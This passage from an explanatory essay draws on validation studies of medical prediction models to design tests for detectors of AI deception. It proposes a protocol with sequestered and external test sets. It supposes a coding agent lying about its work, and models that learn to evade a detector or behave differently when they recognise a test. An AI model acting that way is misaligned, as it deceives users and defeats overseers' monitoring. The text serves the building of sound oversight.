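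These failures are the reason for external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a different place, time or source than its development data. A deception detector needs the same test, on transcripts that its developers did not write or choose. The transcripts should also stop at the point where the detector has to decide. Otherwise, it could flag a transcript because the user later complains that an answer was false, which is too late to stop the lie.

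External validation can also support a model. In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system tunes on its own past patients, and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four systems and found that it did better than the first version in all four. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

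| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds also differed greatly between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. A detector's threshold may transfer just as badly from one company's models to another's.

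The results also depend on which cases the researchers excluded. Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that hour. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60 to 42 percent.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

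A model can do well on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data for reasons that have little to do with disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University hospital systems. Their neural network, trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images, had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

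At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH. Ranking patients by hospital system alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gave an AUROC of 0.861. The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right on more than 99.9 percent of images from those two systems, so the pneumonia network could easily have used the hospital system to predict pneumonia.

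The results within each system support this explanation. The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on the pooled patients, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Many of the pooled comparisons were between a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH, and the network could rank such a pair correctly just by recognizing the hospital.

Zech and colleagues also tested the explanation directly by building training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two systems. When pneumonia was ten times as common in one system as in the other, the network did better on new patients from the same mixture, but not on patients from Indiana.

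The resulting rule is to test medical prediction models across sites and report each site's results separately. If most of the deceptive transcripts come from one model and most of the harmless ones from another, a deception detector can likewise get a high pooled AUROC by recognising the models' writing styles.

Testing a model at a new site does not always expose a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work there too. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* gives this warning about X-ray models whose performance came mostly from shortcuts. Comparing matched cases is a more direct check. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) describe a network for detecting hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fractured and healthy hips from similar patients,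 and to 0.52 when they also matched factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the order. Researchers could check a deception detector the same way by pairing each deceptive transcript with a harmless one that has the same characters, tools and length.

### Why reviewers excluded 258 of 319 papers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published hundreds of models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers from the first nine months of 2020, and 319 were still relevant after they had read the full texts. They excluded 258 of those because the methods were too poorly documented to reproduce, and reviewed the other 61 in detail. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use. (In the final version, from 2021, Roberts and colleagues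 count 62 papers instead of 61 and reach the same conclusion.)

Of the 215 excluded papers on deep learning, 61 percent did not properly explain how the researchers chose the final model, 58 percent how they prepared the images, and 49 percent how they trained the network. The first omission matters most for adaptive reuse, because readers can't correct the final model's score for selection without knowing whether it was the only candidate or the best of fifty.

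Roberts and colleagues checked the remaining 61 papers with PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of prediction models. A high risk of bias means that flaws in the study could have distorted its results. Fifty-four papers had a high risk in at least one of the tool's four areas, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. The last column gives the equivalent of each area for a study of a deception detector.

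| Area | Papers with low risk | A typical problem | Question for a detector study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 of 61 | Adults with COVID-19, but children as controls | Do deceptive and harmless transcripts come from the same models and scenarios? |
| Predictors | 19 of 61 | Features that nobody could identify or check | Does the detector use information that it would lack in real use? |
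| Outcomes | 24 of 61 | Unchecked labels from public datasets | Who decided which transcripts were deceptive, and had they seen the detector's scores? |
| Analysis | 10 of 61 | Few patients and a single internal test set | How many independent cases are there, and how many versions did the developer try? |

Sixteen papers used the same public collection of pneumonia X-rays as controls, often without mentioning that the patients were one to five years old. A model could therefore separate them from adults with COVID-19 by recognising that they were children. Other public collections combined older ones under new names. One paper's supposedly external test used a dataset that contained both of the model's training sets.

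Roberts and colleagues also warn that when many groups compete on one public dataset, "community-wide overfitting" can occur even if each group takes precautions. They did not measure this effect. The replications with photographs found that such reuse did little harm, but those test sets had thousands of images, whereas only 6 of 32 COVID-19 diagnosis models had a test set of more than 1,000.

Reporting checklists address the missing information. TRIPOD+AI covers what researchers should report about a prediction model, including one built with machine learning. The original TRIPOD already required them to describe every step of model building and the method of internal validation. STARD-AI covers studies of how accurately an AI system diagnoses a condition, so it is the closest match for a study of a detector. PROBAST+AI, which updates PROBAST, is for judging a study instead of writing one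 up. A developer needs both kinds of tool because a paper can describe a badly biased test in complete detail.

### Internal, internal-external and external validation

Collins and colleagues classify model validation by where the test data come from. Internal validation uses data from the same source as the development data, and external validation uses data from a different source. Internal-external validation uses data from several sites, leaving out one site at a time to test a model developed on the others.

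The simplest internal test is to score a model on its own training data, which is badly misleading when the sample is small. Collins and colleagues show this with records of 20,207 injured patients, of whom about 15 percent died within 28 days. They repeatedly drew small samples and built models from four useful measurements and ten random ones. The AUROC was 0.815 with all the data, but with samples of 200 patients it ranged from 0.7 to almost 1 when each model was scored on the patients used to build it.

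The usual remedy in machine learning is to set some of the data aside at random, but Collins and colleagues advise against this for small datasets. If a researcher builds a model on 140 patients and tests it on the other 60, there are fewer patients to learn from and only about nine deaths in the test. The researcher may also be tempted to split the data again until the result looks good. They recommend bootstrapping instead:

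1. Build the model on all the data and record its score on the same data.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed.
3. Build another model on that sample in exactly the same way.
4. Subtract its score on the original data from its score on the new sample. The difference shows how much the method flatters itself.
5. Repeat this about 500 times and subtract the average difference from the score in step 1.

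If a detector scores 0.95 on its own training data and the average difference is 0.07, the corrected AUROC is 0.88.

Bootstrapping works well for a linear probe, which takes little compute to retrain, but it is impractical for a large language model. It also can't correct for overfitting caused by decisions that a program can't repeat, such as when a developer reads the failed transcripts and then rewrites the training examples. Most AI safety tests therefore still need a held-out set, even though setting one aside leaves less data for development.

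Internal-external validation uses every site for both building and testing. Researchers used it for a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will get worse, with data on 74,944 patients from nine UK regions. They built the model on eight regions and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until every region had been the test set. AUROC was always between 0.75 and 0.77. They then built the final model on all the data. A team with ten deception datasets could do the same with datasets instead of regions. The default deception probe's results varied so widely across such a collection that an average would hide most of what the test revealed.

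For external validation, Collins and colleagues prefer later studies by independent researchers, since developers have little reason to publish bad results. They note that many of these studies are too small. In the third part of the same series, Riley and colleagues set the sample size by the precision wanted. The researcher decides how wide the interval may be for each measure, calculates the number of cases needed for each and uses the largest. For a rate such as sensitivity, with s as the expected rate and d as the acceptable margin, the usual approximation is

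n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

Measuring a sensitivity of about 90 percent to within 5 points requires 139 deceptive cases, and measuring a false positive rate of about 1 percent to within half a point requires 1,522 harmless ones.

The pneumonia study shows why this calculation is needed. Its Indiana set had 3,807 X-rays but only 39 with pneumonia. The network trained on NIH images alone had an AUROC of 0.750 at NIH and 0.725 at Indiana, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the confidence interval for Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the result is also compatible with a drop of 0.10.

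### Test data that developers can't see

A sequestered test set is held by an independent party that keeps it from developers and limits and records its use. The developer submits a finished model, and the holder runs it and returns a result. This prevents the developer from training on the items and makes the number of attempts known. Most of the COVID-19 papers that Roberts and colleagues excluded did not make that number clear.

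US medical regulators have long treated test data as less useful the more it is reused. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology discourages manufacturers from testing repeatedly on the same data. Under the guidance, manufacturers that still do so should draw test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time, limit how often they use each case, and remove images from outdated equipment. They should also show developers only summary results and log every access to the data. If each test drew 200 cases from a collection of 1,000, ten tests would use each case about twice on average, compared with ten times if every test used the same 200 cases.

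In 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators also published principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles require training and test data to be independent, and they list patients, sites and data collection methods as possible sources of dependence. By that standard, two transcripts from the same scenario are dependent.

Updates make independence harder to maintain, because a manufacturer may want to test each new version on the same cases. Gossmann and colleagues (2021) studied this problem for devices that keep changing and adapted Thresholdout, the noisy held-out method, to AUROC. In their simulations, it greatly reduced overfitting to the test data but made the reported scores slightly less precise.

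The holder can also limit the damage by returning less information. Suppose the holder says only "pass" or "fail" and stops testing at the first pass. A developer who submits a fourth detector must then have seen three fails, so that detector could have been chosen before testing began. The simple correction for testing several models therefore applies. With at most five submissions and a 1 percent chance of wrongly passing each one, the chance of any wrong pass is at most 5 percent.

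This guarantee no longer holds if the holder explains why a detector failed or shows the developer the transcripts it missed. Sequestering the data also does not address dataset shift.

### Whether any model is ever validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that a prediction model can never be "validated". Patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time, so a successful external test shows only that the model worked in that place at that time. Most of their examples are models that worked well somewhere. One, which predicted deaths from COVID-19, had an average AUROC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its 95 percent prediction interval, the range to expect in one further group, was 0.63 to 0.87.

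AUROC can also stay steady while a model's predicted probabilities become less accurate. EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, its average prediction rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent between 2001 and 2011, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. It overestimated the risk by a factor of 1.4 in 2001 and 2.7 in 2011, but its AUROC showed no steady decline.

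A model can score lower at a new site even if it has no fault. In a study of 104 cardiovascular models, the median AUROC was 0.76 in development and 0.64 in external tests. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the drop to the external patients, who were more alike and therefore harder to rank. A detector may likewise score lower on a new set of transcripts because the lies there are subtler or the honest answers look more suspicious.

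Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* and propose recurring local validation instead. Each hospital would test the model on its own patients before using it and keep repeating the test. They argue that researchers usually choose external datasets because they are available, not because they represent the patients hospitals will use the model on. They also doubt that one model should work everywhere if its inputs reflect how a hospital operates. In a longer version, *All models are local* (2023), they write that they would be suspicious of a model that predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

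Under the proposal, a hospital first runs the model in "silent mode", recording its predictions without showing them to doctors, and later compares the predictions with what happened to the patients. The hospital then adjusts the model and keeps checking it.

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither considers one external test sufficient, and both want models monitored and updated. Van Calster and colleagues want more external studies in more places, while Youssef and colleagues doubt that a hospital can learn what it needs to know from studies done elsewhere. Evidence from the second Epic model supports parts of both arguments. Tests in four hospital systems showed how much its performance varied, which no single hospital could have discovered, but each hospital still needed its own threshold.

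Local validation is less practical for AI safety than for sepsis prediction. The Michigan hospital had 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, and its doctors learned from ordinary care which patients had sepsis. If deception is rare, a company would have to read a huge random sample of transcripts to find enough cases, and readers might not recognise all of them. False alarms are much easier to measure locally. It therefore makes sense to estimate sensitivity in external tests with known cases and to check the false positive rate repeatedly on each company's own traffic.

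### From patients to transcripts

Before borrowing a medical rule, a developer has to decide what plays the part of the patient or the hospital.

| In medicine | In an AI safety test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A scenario with all its variants, or a whole model if the claim is about models | Never put parts of one patient's counterpart on both sides of a split |
| Site | A model family, a company or a group of users | Hold out whole sites and report each one separately |
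| Disease | A kind of misbehaviour, such as lying about test results | Define it before labelling, and don't extend the claim to other kinds |
| Scanner or laboratory method | The harness, prompt format or judge model | Repeat the test when it changes |
| Device update | A new version of the detector or of the model it monitors | Test again, on fresh items if possible |

The first row is the easiest to get wrong. Roberts and colleagues ask researchers to state how they kept all images of one patient in the same part of the data, since two scans of the same chest look alike. Twenty runs of one scenario are related in the same way.

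Small technical changes can matter as much as new patients. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) describes a test of a program for finding lung nodules on 21 CT scans. The program detected 57 of 126 nodules on the original scans, but only 33 after Soliman processed the scans to imitate thicker slices. The size of the loss is uncertain because the test used so few scans. A new chat template or tool format could have a similar effect on a probe, even though the conversation means the same to a human reader.

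The last row covers two different events. Updating a medical device does not change the patients, but an AI company may update both its detector and the model that the detector monitors. After an update to the monitored model, the old transcripts come from a model that is no longer in use. Running the same scenarios on the new model gives up-to-date transcripts, but the developer has already seen those scenarios.

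### A protocol for a deception detector

Suppose a company wants to claim that its detector flags at least 80 percent of transcripts in which a coding agent lies about its work, and at most 1 percent of harmless ones. The claim covers one agent and one kind of lie. Before anyone builds a detector, the company writes 300 scenarios in which the agent lies, each paired with a harmless version that differs only in that the agent tells the truth. It also collects 3,000 harmless transcripts from real use, no more than one per user. It then splits the data at random by whole scenario and user, and an outside group prepares a further test.

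| Part | Deceptive scenarios | Harmless transcripts from real use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 150 | 800 | Build and compare detectors |
| Threshold | 0 | 1,000 | Set the threshold |
| Sequestered test | 150 | 1,200 | Decide pass or fail |
| External test | 139 | 1,522 | Estimate performance elsewhere |

Each twin stays with its scenario. The developers may use the development part as often as they like. They compare detectors by leaving out one group of related scenarios at a time, as in internal-external validation.

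The developers set the threshold at the second-highest score among the 1,000 threshold transcripts, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. The expected false positive rate is then about 0.2 percent. They aim well below the 1 percent limit because a detector whose true rate was close to it would usually fail the test. They then lock the detector by fixing its weights, input format and threshold, and give the holder a copy. Locking the threshold prevents a problem that Roberts and colleagues found in most COVID-19 papers, which calculated sensitivity at an unstated threshold using the test data alone.

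The holder runs the locked detector on the sequestered part. The detector passes if it flags at least 132 of the 150 deceptive transcripts and raises at most 4 false alarms on the 1,200 harmless ones. A detector with a true sensitivity of only 80 percent would have less than a 1 percent chance of flagging 132 or more, and one with a true false positive rate of 1 percent would have less than a 1 percent chance of raising 4 or fewer false alarms. A detector with a true sensitivity of 90 percent and a threshold set this way has about a 70 percent chance of passing.

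These figures apply only if the 150 scenarios are independent. Writing that many distinct scenarios is hard, and running each one several times helps only a little. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, running 94 scenarios four times each gives about as much information as running 150 independent scenarios once. Evaluators would then need to recalculate the pass mark to allow for the correlation.

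The holder keeps a log of each submission's date, a fingerprint of the detector's files, the sender's name and the result. The developer learns only whether the detector passed. After five submissions without a pass, testing on this set ends. The log should also cover queries to the development part. Those queries don't weaken the sequestered result, but readers need a record of them to judge any development score the company publishes.

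After a detector passes, the holder publishes the counts, including how often the detector scored a deceptive transcript above its harmless twin. A detector that passes the main test but does badly on the twins is probably reacting to the subject of the scenarios.

The outside group then runs the same locked detector on its own scenarios and, if possible, on another company's agent. This test has no pass mark, and the earlier precision calculation determines its size. If the threshold transfers badly, as it would have between the four hospital systems, the company can lock a procedure for setting the threshold instead of a number, such as "take the second-highest score from 1,000 local harmless transcripts". The external test must then follow that procedure with separate local transcripts, and the claim applies only to users who do the same.

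The company retires the sequestered set after the first pass or the fifth failure, whichever comes first. It also retires the set if any item leaks or if the agent's tasks change so much that the scenarios no longer resemble them. Retired scenarios can join the development data. The next version of the detector needs a new set, so someone has to keep writing scenarios, about 150 for each claim.

The protocol does not show that the detector works on other models with hidden aims. To claim that it works on at least 80 percent of such models, with the same 1 percent chance of a wrong pass, the company would need to test it on at least 21 independently made model organisms and succeed on every one.

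### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Doctors disagree about diagnoses too. Van Calster and colleagues describe seven expert radiologists who labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and agreed unanimously on only 52. But medicine can often settle a case later, through a laboratory test, an operation or the patient's death. There may be no way to settle later whether a model was deceptive, because the label depends on what the model believed and intended. If more than 18 of the protocol's 150 "deceptive" transcripts were really honest mistakes, a perfect detector would fail. A company that noticed this might be tempted to relabel the transcripts its detector missed, and the test would then measure agreement with the detector.

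Hospitals also know roughly how common sepsis is among their patients, but nobody has a comparable figure for strategic deception by AI systems. A review team can use the protocol to establish the two error rates for the kind of transcript it covers, but without a base rate the team can't work out what share of the alarms will be true.

The largest difference is that an AI model may react to the test. A hospital's new program does not change how pneumonia looks. Medicine does have a milder version of the problem. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a successful model can make its own predictions wrong, because doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent some of the predicted deaths. An AI model, however, may change in a way that defeats the detector itself. If a developer trains a model to avoid alarms, the number of alarms may fall because the model has stopped deceiving users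 or because it has learned to deceive them in ways the detector misses.

The holder of a sequestered set therefore has to keep its scenarios out of the training data of both the detector and the monitored model. If the developer has used the detector's scores in training, transcripts from before that training no longer represent the model, and the holder needs new transcripts and an independent way to label them. Even if the scenarios stay secret, a model may recognise a test by its style. A hospital can assume that a patient's lungs look the same whether or not the X-ray belongs to a study, but a developer has to check whether each new model behaves the same in tests as it does in use.
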